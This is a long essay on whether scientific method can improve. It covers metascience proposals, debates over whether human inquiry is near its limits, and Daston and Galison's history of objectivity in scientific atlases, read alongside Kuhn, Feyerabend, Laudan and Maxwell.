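# Can the Scientific Method Improve? What the History of Research Suggests About the Limits of Present Methods

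## What it would mean for the scientific method to improve

The scientific method usually refers to how researchers turn observations into accepted knowledge. Schoolbooks present it as a short sequence: observe, form a hypothesis, predict what should happen if it is true, test the prediction, and revise. Philosophers have argued about the details since antiquity, and scientists have changed the practice considerably since the seventeenth century. Some thinkers believe human inquiry is already close to the best any intelligence could achieve, while others expect future science to make today's look slow and wasteful.

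Most historians and philosophers doubt that the schoolbook sequence describes what scientists do. James Bryant Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, wrote in 1951, "There is no such thing as the scientific method" (quoted in Woodcock 2014). He thought that if there were, the history of physics, chemistry and biology would reveal it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method*, scientific work varies so much by discipline, time and place that an account of all of it would be either a mass of detail or a few trivial generalities. In Prospect's *Why I'm skeptical about the unique power of the "scientific method"* (2020), a veteran scientist says that researchers categorise, guess and test much as lawyers and detectives do. But *Is the scientific method a myth?* distinguishes claims about what scientists do from claims about what they ought to do, and defends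 general principles of the second kind for every science. An ecologist and a particle physicist can work quite differently and still be held to the same standards of good inference.

### Five things that can change

Philosophers often define "method" narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from the values behind it, such as objectivity, and from the techniques, equipment and institutional controls through which scientists apply it, though it notes that the boundaries are fuzzy. A broader definition is more useful for asking whether method can improve, because a change in any of these can change what people come to know. Method in this broad sense has five parts: norms, study designs, rules of inference, instruments and institutions.

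Norms are the standards of conduct scientists hold one another to. Isaac Newton defended one when he said that he framed no hypotheses, by which he meant that scientists should infer explanations from observations and not invent systems. Many of his readers in continental Europe objected that his law of gravitation named no physical cause, and Newton in effect answered by changing what an explanation had to contain.

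A study design specifies what a researcher will compare. Aristotle started from careful observation but did not intervene in what he observed. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest constant.

Researchers use rules of inference to draw conclusions from results. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill set out rules for finding the cause of an effect by looking for a circumstance that is present whenever the effect is present, absent whenever the effect is absent, or varies with the effect. If every guest who ate the oysters fell ill and every guest who skipped them stayed well, Mill's rules point to the oysters as the cause.

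Instruments extend what anyone can observe or calculate, as the microscope did for living tissue.

Institutions decide who gets money, posts and space in journals. Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022) quotes a proposal to change how funders choose projects, from Michael Nielsen, who helped to pioneer quantum computing, and Kanjun Qiu. Funders normally back the grant applications with the highest average score from reviewers. Nielsen and Qiu suggest backing the ones that reviewers disagree about most. Suppose five reviewers each give one project seven out of ten, while another project gets three tens and two ones. The second project has a lower average, 6.4 against 7, but it would be funded under their proposal because its scores vary more. Their reasoning is that a funder may prefer a modest chance of an outstanding success to a high chance of a modest one.

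Proposals like this belong to metascience, the empirical study of how researchers work and how they could work better. In *A Vision of Metascience*, Nielsen and Qiu want it to be a design practice as well as a research field. They hope for "metascience entrepreneurs" who would build improvements in the social processes of science that can spread. Nintil's more critical *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* describes their vision as optimistic, with an enormous space of possible arrangements still to explore.

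### Three ways of being better

One method can beat another in at least three respects. Researchers who use it may reach fewer false conclusions. They may learn more from the same data. Or they may discover more per year with the same people and money. (The condition about people and money matters. A country that doubles its number of scientists may well get more discoveries, but its method is what it was.)

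These can conflict. Suppose researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. They accept a result if chance alone would produce one that strong at most 5% of the time, and their studies are large enough to detect a true effect 80% of the time. They would announce 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones (5% of the 900 false hypotheses), so 36% of their announced discoveries would be wrong.

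Now suppose the researchers tighten the threshold from 5% to 0.5% and keep their studies the same size. False discoveries drop to four or five, about 8% of all discoveries. True discoveries also drop, from 80 to about 50, because many real effects no longer meet the threshold. To get back to 80, the researchers would have to make each study about 70% larger, which takes more money and time. Whether having fewer but more reliable discoveries is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake does. A wrong drug dose may harm patients for years, while a wrong lead in the search for a new alloy may waste only a month of someone's work.

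Another kind of improvement is learning more from the same data. An astronomer might apply a better statistical model to old photographic plates and find a variable star that her predecessors missed, without making any new observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, uses Einstein as his example of someone who got further than his colleagues from the same evidence. A faster gene sequencer, by contrast, lets biologists discover more per year without learning more from each reading.

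### Why method might matter more than findings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given a reason to care more about method than about any single finding. A rather shallow contribution that helps every field can be worth more than a profound one confined to a single field, mostly because its benefit is multiplied across them. Relativity let thousands of physicists tackle problems that had been out of reach, but it is of little use to a geneticist or a palaeontologist. Basic statistics, the thermometer, the computer and the peer-reviewed journal are useful across most of science.

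Bostrom imagines a cheap, safe drug that raises cognitive performance by 1%. No individual would notice much. But if all the world's scientists took it (he puts their number at 10 million), it would add roughly as much to scientific progress each year as 100,000 extra scientists, which is more than even an Einstein contributes at his peak.

The calculation estimates the benefit of better methods but not the effort needed to achieve it. Scientists would presumably adopt a tool on their own if it took little effort and had no drawbacks, so the remaining improvements may be hard to find or hard to spread. The calculation also assumes that discovery rises in proportion to the quality of thinking, which some people who think science is near its limits deny.

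### The near-optimality claim

The near-optimality claim is that present human methods of inquiry are close to the best that any intelligence could use. Hardly anybody asserts it in those words, but three positions are similar to it, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, holds that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he argues that the brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. The only hardware limits on thought are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

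Deutsch argues that if another species had a special organ for concepts closed to us, a person could have an artificial equivalent added. He says such an organ could only be a computer, joined to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals would do the same job. The astrophysicist Martin Rees disagrees with Deutsch about the limits of human understanding. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Rees wrote that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

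Patel doubted that speed and memory expand so easily. He also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He argued that when so many people score this low, the cause has to be software, meaning knowledge and habits of thought. People can acquire these, as his own relatives learned languages when they had to migrate.

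This argument is about what people can understand, so someone could accept every step and still think today's journals and statistics dreadful. It would count against Deutsch's position if some other mind had a successful explanation that trained people could not follow, however long they took and whatever aids they used. One candidate comes from the economist Noah Smith, who describes "cloud laws" in his newsletter Noahpinion. These are regularities that an AI system could exploit but that are too diffuse for a person to intuit or pass on. Smith thinks human language may obey laws of this kind. Deutsch could still say that the only obstacle is memory, which makes his claim hard to refute. Cases in which people do catch up with a machine support Deutsch's claim. Smith mentions that after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had been open for 87 years,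 the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask where machines could far outperform people. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, distinguishes three limits on human ability: computation in chess, the nature of the task itself in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. It argues that most tasks are not like chess. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* similarly argues that more computing power always helps in chess because the game has simple rules and no hidden information, whereas inventing a technology depends at least as much on knowledge.

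Narayanan and Kapoor call the intrinsic limit "irreducible error", the error that remains because what is being predicted is partly random. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, anyone who knows this can be right 60% of the time by always calling heads. More intelligence would not improve on that unless someone found a way to measure the toss in progress. Chaotic systems set a related limit, because a tiny measurement error soon grows into a large prediction error. A superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed, but, as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues, it could not recover the information that chaos makes inaccessible.

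The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people on the African savanna as good as possible at skills such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never based their argument on biology. They think people perform near the limit because of their tools and training. They add that the limit can change, since better polls improve election forecasts, and they do not claim that progress will stop. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Smith quotes, has a similar view. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. He grants that individual people fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines have more speed and memory, but he says people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

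A fair test gives people and machines the same data, then gives the machines more computing power. It needs a rule about which tools the people may use, or it ends up comparing one machine with another. If the machines pull far ahead, the task was more like chess than it looked. If both level off at about the same error, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that task, and they have suggested political forecasting and persuasion as places to look. Science could still improve despite such a limit. If medical research lacks knowledge, for example, better instruments and more trials could still advance it considerably.

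Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that the need for experiments limits how fast science can advance. In *Thinkism*, on The Technium, he coins that word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations run faster, but researchers still have to check them against real systems, which takes as long as those systems take to run. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science and ask questions no human would. In the shorter *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that success often goes to whoever keeps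 repeating the experiment until it works.

On this view, experiment is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of research however fast the other steps become. Records of how researchers spend their time on projects could test this. If most of it goes into growing or building things and waiting for results, Kelly is right about what limits the speed. If most of it goes into deciding what to try, applying for money and repeating badly designed experiments, then thought and organisation matter more than he allows. Discoveries that went unnoticed for decades in published data would also count against him, since they required no new experiment.

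The opposing view is that people found today's methods recently, by trial and error, and that there is no special reason to think these methods are final. Aristotle's account of inquiry had no place for the controlled experiment. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that Aristotle's followers leapt too quickly from particular cases to general laws, then proposed a replacement so rigid that historians struggle to find anyone who used it. Mill later faulted Bacon's followers for ignoring what scientists actually do. Nobody derived the present mixture of methods from first principles, and it would be quite a coincidence if the search for better ones had ended in our lifetimes. Nielsen and Qiu think it likely that aliens would have radically different social processes for supporting science. But trial and error can also produce things that last, as it presumably did with the wheel. The argument from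 history therefore needs examples of techniques that made a large difference and that people could have adopted generations earlier, because they required no new knowledge. A long run of careful reforms that changed nothing would be evidence against it.

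## How standards of objectivity changed from the eighteenth century to the twentieth

In *Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (2007) date the rise of scientific objectivity to the middle of the nineteenth century, though it now sounds like part of the definition of science. Finding out when scientists adopted a standard they now regard as obvious is one way to judge whether present methods are final.

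The two historians think earlier scientists had different priorities, not that they were careless. Galison told Pleshkov and Surman, in *Objectivity and Beyond*, that Newton mainly wanted universal, quantitative laws and Descartes mainly wanted certainty. Neither worried much about forcing a pet theory onto what he saw, which is the fear behind objectivity in the modern sense. Daston (2016) points out in *Leaves of Truth* that the word "objective" also changed meaning. It used to refer to things as they appear to the mind, while "subjective" referred to things in themselves, and the two meanings swapped around 1840.

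### Why the evidence comes from atlases

Daston and Galison took most of their evidence from scientific atlases, which are books of pictures that show the people in a field what its objects look like, such as birds, fossils, clouds or skulls. Galison came across them by accident while studying the instruments of particle physics. He found atlases of particle tracks whose authors said they had learned from medical doctors, which physicists hardly ever say. He then found thousands more atlases in the basement of Stanford's medical library. The pair drew on two or three thousand, dating from the late seventeenth century to the present.

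*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992), the article that began the project, explains why a science needs atlases. No two livers are quite alike, and researchers cannot compare or generalise until they agree on what a typical liver looks like. An atlas maker has to choose which liver to show and from which side. Atlas makers often defended these choices in their prefaces, and students then learned from the pictures what to look for. Historians can therefore use an atlas to learn both what its maker considered accurate and what the next generation was taught to see.

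Galison was amazed to find scientists who knowingly gave up the colour, precision and depth of field that an artist could offer and used a blurry black-and-white photograph instead. Their choice shows that they valued objectivity more than these qualities.

The dates and the tools suggest that the camera did not cause the change by itself. In 1733 the English anatomist William Cheselden published drawings of skeletons that his artists had traced with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image through a lens. He corrected the lines himself wherever he thought the anatomy needed it. A century later scientists used the same device and tried as hard as they could not to correct anything. Scientists also began to object to idealised pictures long before photographs became common in medical atlases, after the 1870s.

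Daston and Galison conclude that the norm had changed. They use the term "epistemic virtue" for a norm of conduct that scientists follow to gain knowledge, and they describe three at length: truth-to-nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgement.

### Truth-to-nature and the perfect skeleton

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. To prepare it, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it upright, and checked the position of the bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. To get the proportions right, he put up two grids of cord, one 4 feet from the skeleton and the other 40. His artist stood where the two grids lined up and copied the skeleton square by square onto a plate ruled in the same way.

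Albinus chose a skeleton for his engravings that was male, of middle height and well proportioned. He still found it "not altogether so perfect", so he corrected its flaws in the picture, as a portrait painter might leave out a blemish. He saw no conflict between being exact and being perfect. He wanted to show the human skeleton, and he regarded any particular skeleton as only an approximation to it.

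This is truth-to-nature, the norm of depicting the ideal type behind varying specimens. Botanists followed it too. Daston describes a late eighteenth-century watercolour by the botanical artist Franz Bauer that looks entirely lifelike but shows kinds of leaf (heart-shaped, three-lobed, arrow-shaped) rather than any leaf that ever grew. The poet Goethe, who also studied anatomy and plants, argued that a single observation depends on the observer's mood, the light, the weather and much else, so a naturalist has to look at many cases to work out the type. He saw leaving out details as a precaution against error.

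Truth-to-nature guards against mistaking an accident of one specimen for a feature of the whole kind. A student who learns anatomy from a man with a cracked rib, for example, might conclude that ribs normally have cracks. But the norm also lets in the expert's taste and theory. Albinus wanted bones that showed strength and agility and were "beautiful and pleasing to the eye", and he assumed that a perfect skeleton was a man's. Palaeontologists of the period completed their broken fossils in the same spirit. A reader of such a book cannot tell which parts the author saw and which he corrected or filled in.

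In 1869 the botanical artist Walter Fitch jokingly warned beginners against drawing an odd orchid correctly, because the drawing might upset some authority's favourite theory.

### Mechanical objectivity and the splash

The physicist Arthur Worthington spent about twenty years studying how drops splash, and for most of that time he drew them. The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)* describes his method. He let a drop fall in the dark and lit it with a very short flash at a chosen moment. The image stayed on his eye long enough for him to attend to it. He repeated this with fresh drops until the drawing was finished, then delayed the flash by about another thousandth of a second and began the next drawing.

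In 1894 Worthington and a colleague, R. S. Cole, finally photographed the splashes. The old spark was too dim for a camera, and when they made it brighter it lasted four or five thousandths of a second, long enough for the drop to blur. They switched to a spark that probably lasted less than ten millionths of a second. *The Splash of a Drop* (Worthington, 1895) reports that the photographs confirmed many details of the drawings but showed much less regular splashes. He had drawn neat, symmetrical crowns and stars, but in the photographs the rays were uneven and some were missing.

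Arthur Worthington gave two reasons why his published drawings of splashes were more regular than his photographs. First, when he looked back through his original drawings, he found many irregular ones. He had left these out of the published series because the same irregularity never occurred twice, and so his mind had filled with an ideal splash, an "Auto-Splash", that perhaps never happens. Second, he had not always seen the irregularities. Several times he watched a splash while the camera recorded it and noted that it was "quite regular", but the photograph showed that it was not. He thought that an observer can attend to only some of the rays, picks the evenly spaced ones and imagines the rest.

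This is unusually good evidence for a change of method, because the eye and the camera recorded the same event. It is limited, however, because Worthington mentions only "several cases" and admits that the darkness needed for photography made it harder to see. But when he flashed one of the photographs onto a screen, most viewers called it a regular star until they examined it in steady light.

Mechanical objectivity, the norm of recording what is there with as little human intervention as possible, was a moral matter as well as a technical one. Wilson Bentley, who photographed snowflakes in Vermont from about 1885, edited his pictures to remove irregularities. Richard Neuhaus published photographs in Berlin in 1893 that kept the snowflakes' broken and missing arms, and he called Bentley's improvements "entirely gratuitous". Both men used cameras, so their quarrel was about how a scientist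 ought to behave. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow told an audience in 1877 that he had tried for thirty years to get rid of his subjective side and had still not entirely succeeded.

This norm guards against the researcher's own expectations but lets in whatever the instrument and the specimen add. In a chapter for Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), Galison describes Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig who drew crystals as they looked through his microscope in the 1850s. Funke knew that the optics caused the yellow edges and bent corners, but he drew them anyway because he thought it his duty to draw what he saw. In 1927 the pathologist Erwin Christeller printed tissue sections with their ragged edges as proof that nobody had tidied them.

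A machine-made record can also leave out a great deal. Worthington took his first photographs by letting mercury fall onto the photographic plate, and they showed only the outline of the part that touched it. *A Study of Splashes*, his later book, raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Photography as Science*, a paper about those experiments, argues that Worthington had to turn what his apparatus recorded into knowledge, because the record was not self-explanatory.

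### Trained judgement and the X-ray

X-rays made this difficulty impossible to ignore, because nobody could draw an alternative picture. Rudolf Grashey, whose atlas of normal X-ray images went through six printings between 1905 and 1939, at first believed strictly in mechanical objectivity. He avoided retouching and marked the few places where he had added a contour by hand.

But he knew that an untouched X-ray could still mislead. Some parts of the body don't show on the plate, and some marks on the plate match nothing that an anatomist finds in dissection. If the operator shifts the tube or turns the limb slightly, one contour disappears and another appears. The image also flattens a solid body, and the only way to learn how that changes the appearance of each part was to X-ray a skeleton with metal tags attached.

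Grashey's hardest problem was telling harmless variations from disease. He would show only real wrists, where Albinus could have shown one perfect wrist, and a doctor cannot learn from a single real wrist how much healthy wrists vary. Grashey therefore collected striking but harmless variations and published them as what he called "wanted posters", so that a doctor who saw one in a patient would not mistake it for disease. The pictures were made mechanically, but doctors needed practice to use them.

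Later atlas makers openly endorsed trained judgment. The preface to a 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings promises to train the reader's eye until he can reach a diagnosis "from subjective criteria". It recommends measurements wherever possible, but calls a "seeing eye", which comes from complete familiarity with the material, the most valuable instrument in the field. The physicist Patrick Blackett gave similar advice in his 1952 foreword to an atlas of particle tracks, writing that a physicist has to study many photographs of every known kind of event before he can notice an unknown one.

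Trained judgement is the norm of letting experienced experts interpret records. These experts differ from the ideal observer of Albinus's time, the eighteenth century, whom Galison describes as a genius or sage who could see behind appearances. Twentieth-century experts had gone through a long training that others could go through too. The norm guards against mistaking an artefact or a harmless variation for a finding, but it allows errors that experts share. If everyone in a field has learned from the same atlas, they may all misread the same shadow, and they will tell an outsider who objects that he lacks a trained eye.

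### Later norms did not replace earlier ones

Daston told Pleshkov and Surman that epistemic virtues accumulate, much as a person who learns to be loyal does not stop being honest. Telling the history in this order makes it sound like three regimes, each overthrown by the next. She and Galison wrote it roughly that way in 1992 but later decided that they had been wrong. She said they had been "in the thrall of a sequential view."

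The older norms are still easy to find. A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) notes that field guides show a composite bird or plant because birdwatchers want to identify the species, and that specialists still prefer drawing to photography for diagramming brain lesions and mapping the Moon. Mechanical objectivity also survives in statistics. *The eye of the beholder*, a study of how public health researchers read statistical results, describes significance testing as a mechanical procedure that removes expert judgement from inference. The researcher compares a calculated number with a threshold instead of judging the result herself.

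Galison saw all three norms at work in the Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration of some 250 people, including him, who joined radio telescopes around the world to make the first picture of a black hole. Above all, they feared publishing a glowing ring and then discovering that their own processing had produced it. Groups of experts used trained judgement to decide what the picture looked like. For mechanical objectivity, a computer chose settings automatically after tests on artificial images. The collaboration then averaged the groups' pictures into something like an ideal image. It also removed one antenna at a time to check that the ring did not depend on any single telescope. The collaboration spent about a year on such tests before it released the picture in April 2019.

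The norms can also conflict. Daston recounts an American case in which a young researcher could not reproduce an experienced colleague's results, though she followed the textbook methods exactly. She also found that the published measurements did not always match the laboratory notebook, and she accused her colleague of falsifying data. Hearings in Congress followed, and officials took more than ten years to clear the accused scientist. Other experienced researchers eventually reproduced the disputed results, and they too sometimes adjusted the method as they went along and left out readings they thought implausible.

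Daston thinks each woman was following a genuine virtue. Her account is charitable, but it also shows the danger, because a dishonest scientist would describe leaving out bad readings in the same words.

### What historians object to

One criticism of Daston and Galison's account concerns its dates. In 1774, nearly a century before mechanical objectivity is supposed to have begun, the anatomist William Hunter published pictures of the pregnant womb that showed individual bodies, and he praised the portrait of an object "exactly as it was seen". Daston and Galison reply that Hunter chose this style because he found natural objects elegant, not because he distrusted his own judgement, and that he also injected the womb with spirits to restore its shape. The reply is fair, but it makes their periods depend on why someone made a picture, which is harder to date than the picture itself.

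The periods overlap just as much at the other end. Their article puts the height of the campaign against individual judgement in the late 1920s, twenty years after Grashey had begun teaching doctors to exercise it. In 1902 a German anatomist pieced some of his figures together from two or three tissue samples, as Albinus might have done, but claimed that using photographs left no room for subjective changes. The periods seem best read as the dates when each norm became common and respectable.

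The choice of sources raises a more serious doubt. Atlases come from sciences that depend on looking, and much of science does not. The *American Scientist* reviewer points out that statistical analysis was another route to objectivity, and that historians have shown it to be just as important. Some mathematicians and philosophers around 1900 wanted to abandon pictures and keep only logical structure. Prefaces have a further weakness, since authors use them to present themselves as they would like to be seen. *Who is the Scientist-Subject?* criticises the book's picture of the scientist as a steel-willed individual driven by conscience to suppress his prejudices and even his skill. Finally, Daston and Galison argue from well-chosen examples without counting how many atlases followed each norm, so it is difficult to say how typical Albinus or Christeller was.

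Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, explains the same change differently. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that professions adopt strict impersonal rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which standardised its cost-benefit calculations under pressure from political opponents. Daston and Galison emphasise an inner struggle with temptation, but their chapter on X-rays contains some evidence for Porter's view. American surgeons demanded witnesses and exact rules for placing the X-ray tube largely because patients' lawyers had begun to use the pictures in malpractice suits.

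None of these objections undermines the basic finding that leading scientists in 1750 thought it a duty to correct their pictures, while many leading scientists in 1890 thought it a fault. The change is a good candidate for an improvement if scientists made it because they had discovered a source of error, but it might not be one if they made it to satisfy a court. Daston says that many critics took any history of objectivity as an attempt to debunk it. She rejects that reading, and a standard that arose at a particular time can still be a good one.

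### Standards that shift without a neutral judge

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known reason to doubt that new standards are better. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared achievement from which they learn which questions to ask and what an answer should look like. In his view, standards change with the paradigm, so supporters of the old and new paradigms each judge the dispute by their own standards.

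One of his examples comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, because they thought that all metals contain phlogiston and that the ores lack it. Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry gave a better account of burning and of changes in weight, but it dropped the question of why metals are alike. Chemists who thought that a theory ought to explain such likenesses had lost an explanation.

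Kuhn later listed five values that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought people could agree on the list and still disagree about a theory, because the values are vague and can conflict. Whether Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's, for instance, depends on what one counts. It was no easier to calculate with, but it needed only one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Kuhn still held that later theories solve more puzzles than earlier ones, though he doubted that this brings them closer to the truth.

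In *Against Method* (1975), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that for every rule of method there are cases in which scientists made progress by breaking it. One such rule is that scientists should give up a theory that contradicts well-established observations. A stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. By the physics that most people accepted in Galileo's day, a moving Earth would have left the stone behind, so under this rule Galileo should have given up the idea that the Earth moves. He kept it and worked out a different account of motion. He also relied on his telescope before anyone had a good theory of why it should show the heavens correctly, and some people who looked through it saw single stars as double. Feyerabend meant his slogan "anything goes" partly as a joke, since it is the only rule left for someone who insists on a rule without exceptions.

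The quarrel over snowflakes fits Kuhn's account well. Neuhaus thought a photograph should show the particular snowflake in front of the camera, while Bentley wanted to show what snowflakes are like in general, and examining more snowflakes could not have settled that disagreement. Worthington's case fits much less well. Someone like Albinus, who used grids of cord to get his proportions right, would also have wanted to know that the eye miscounts the rays of a splash. He could have accepted Worthington's evidence and still pursued his own aim by drawing an ideal splash from photographs. So both sides could have accepted the same evidence on at least one question, whether a trained observer sees what is in front of him.

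Feyerabend's argument also has a gap. He shows that rules of method have exceptions, but a rule with exceptions can still work better than the alternatives most of the time. A doctor who always follows the dosage table will occasionally do worse than one who guesses, but patients should still prefer the first doctor. Identifying such rules requires comparing how often different rules succeed.

### Rules of method as testable claims

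Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, made that comparison the centre of his theory. In *Science and Values* (1984) and an essay of 1987, he argued that a rule of method is an implicit claim about means and ends. The rule "Photograph your specimens", for example, means "if you want to keep your expectations out of the record, photographing is more likely to succeed than drawing". This is a factual claim, so evidence can count for or against it. Worthington's comparison of his own notes with the photographs was a small test of this claim, and photography did better.

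Laudan thought that scientists had changed their methods in this way. Newton's followers officially avoided hypotheses about unobservable things. During the eighteenth century, however, natural philosophers found that theories about invisible fluids and particles explained a good deal. Philosophers eventually revised the rule to allow such hypotheses if their predictions came true. Similarly, medical researchers began to blind their trials after they learned how much the expectations of patients and doctors affect the results.

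On this view, even aims can change for good reasons. A critic can show that a goal is unreachable, or that scientists' own best work does not pursue it. The clearest example is the goal of certainty. According to Daston, certainty was indispensable to science for almost 2,000 years, and even Newton presented his laws of motion as axioms. Scientists later settled for probable knowledge that they expect to revise. Laudan would call that change reasonable, since no science of nature could have achieved certainty.

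His approach also helps explain why the old norms survived. Daston gives the example of an astronomer calculating a comet's path who has one observation that does not fit. A follower of truth-to-nature leaves it out, while a follower of mechanical objectivity keeps it. Suppose that nine readings of an angle are close to 10 degrees and the tenth is 20, so the average of all ten is about 11. Keeping the tenth reading adds an error of about one degree if it was a slip of the pen, but leaving it out misses a discovery if it came from a second comet. Old observatory records could show how often such readings were slips. If nearly all of them were, leaving them out is the better rule for calculating orbits, though keeping them may still be better for finding new objects. The two norms may therefore each be right for a different purpose, so it is not useful to ask which is more objective.

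One objection is that the procedure is circular, because testing a rule of method requires using some rule. Laudan answered that nearly all the rival schools accept the simple principle of preferring the means that have worked more often in the past. That seems enough to get started, though a determined sceptic could reject it.

I think the more damaging problem is practical.

Photography spread in the same decades that scientists gained salaries, laboratories and better microscopes. If biology advanced faster after 1880, nobody can say how much of the gain came from the camera. Testing Laudan's theory requires comparisons like Worthington's, in which he observed the same splash by eye and with a camera, and the historical record contains few of them.

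### Knowledge and method improving each other

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell's theory is more optimistic. Maxwell (2008) begins *Do We Need a Scientific Revolution?* by attacking what he calls standard empiricism, the view that scientists judge theories impartially by the evidence. On this view, scientists may prefer simple or unified theories but may not assume that nature itself is simple or unified.

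Maxwell asks why physicists ignore patchwork theories. Any good theory, such as Newton's, conflicts with some observations, has equations that nobody can solve for certain cases, and does not cover others at all. One could construct a rival that agrees with Newton's theory everywhere else and, for those cases, adds whatever separate laws experiments have established. This patchwork would fit the evidence better than Newton's theory does, but no physicist would consider it. Maxwell concludes that physicists assume the universe has some underlying unity, which would make every patchwork theory false.

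Such an assumption could be mistaken, so he arranges the assumptions of physics in a hierarchy. The top assumption is only that people can gain some knowledge of their local circumstances. Nobody would need to drop it, because inquiry is hopeless if it is false. A lower assumption is that a single unified theory covers all of physics. Specific ideas about what the world is made of come below that, and these have changed repeatedly, from particles that push each other on contact to fields and then to strings. Each assumption comes with a rule of method about what sort of theory to look for. When a specific idea fails, physicists replace it and its rule, and keep the more general assumptions above it.

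Maxwell calls the result positive feedback. As people learn more about the world, they also learn better ways of learning about it. His best example is Einstein's special relativity, which is a theory about space and time but also gives a rule that the laws of any acceptable theory must take the same form for all observers moving at constant velocity. Physicists used the rule to judge new theories, then had to revise it after general relativity. Feedback through instruments is more familiar. A discovery leads to a new instrument, which leads to more discoveries.

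The history of objectivity includes an example that Maxwell does not use. Astronomers used to time a star by pressing a button when it crossed a wire in the telescope. They noticed that an impulsive observer pressed slightly early and a cautious one slightly late, each by a steady amount. They measured this "personal equation" for each observer and corrected for it, so learning about people made their measurements of stars more accurate. Worthington similarly learned about his own eyesight, as well as about splashes, from his sensitive photographic plates.

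Maxwell's argument about unity is open to question. A physicist might reject a patchwork theory because it is clumsy to use and suggests no new experiments, without assuming anything about the universe. Maxwell's theory also fits physics much better than anatomy or medicine, though he thinks it applies to every natural science. Feedback can also work in the wrong direction. Galton, the founder of eugenics, believed that criminals have a recognisable type of face, and in 1878 he published a mechanical way of finding it by exposing one photographic plate to many portraits in turn. The procedure kept the artist's imagination from shaping the image. But it would have produced an average face from any group of people, so it could never have shown him that his belief was wrong.

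Still, Maxwell explains how a change of standards can be more than a change of fashion, which Kuhn leaves unclear. In the cases of the button and the splash, scientists learned something true about observers and adjusted their method to it. These changes were improvements by the old standards as well as the new ones. The change from Albinus's skeletons to Christeller's ragged tissue does not clearly pass this demanding test, since it gave up one good thing for another.

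### The induction over past methods

One could argue that today's standards can probably be improved, because scientists in earlier periods were mostly content with their standards, and later scientists often found ways to improve them. Philosophers make a similar argument about theories. Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day and that scientists later abandoned, such as the theory that heat is a fluid, and others have inferred that scientists will abandon many present theories too.

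The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened on all of *n* occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose we count five past standards: Aristotle's observation without experiment, the demand for certainty, Newton's ban on hypotheses, truth-to-nature and mechanical objectivity. People improved on all five, so the formula gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that they will improve on today's standards too.

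The 86% is unreliable because the list is not a fair sample. Historians write about standards that changed and leave out those that never needed to. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found gaps even in Euclid, whose first proof assumes that two circles cross because they do so in the diagram, so mathematical proof is a weaker example of a lasting standard than it appears. The list also includes truth-to-nature, even though botanists still use it. Scientists found that truth-to-nature did not suit every purpose, which supports the more modest conclusion that present standards are probably incomplete and that some of them will probably survive.

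A stronger objection accepts the induction but denies that it matters much, because improvements may shrink as a method approaches the best possible one. Suppose a field makes 100 avoidable errors a year and each reform halves the number. The errors fall to 50, then 25, then 12.5, and after ten reforms the field makes about one avoidable error every ten years. At each stage someone could truthfully say that every earlier method had proved improvable and that this one would too, but by the tenth stage another reform would hardly be worth the trouble. In sport, for example, sprinters lowered the men's 100 metres record from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, but nobody infers from this that someone will one day run it in five seconds.

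The induction therefore counts against the claim that present methods are perfect, but it has little bearing on the near-optimality claim, that they are close to the best. Assessing that claim would require knowing how large the successive improvements were, which the history of atlases does not show. It shows that Worthington's photographs corrected his drawings, but not how many false beliefs about nature the camera prevented.

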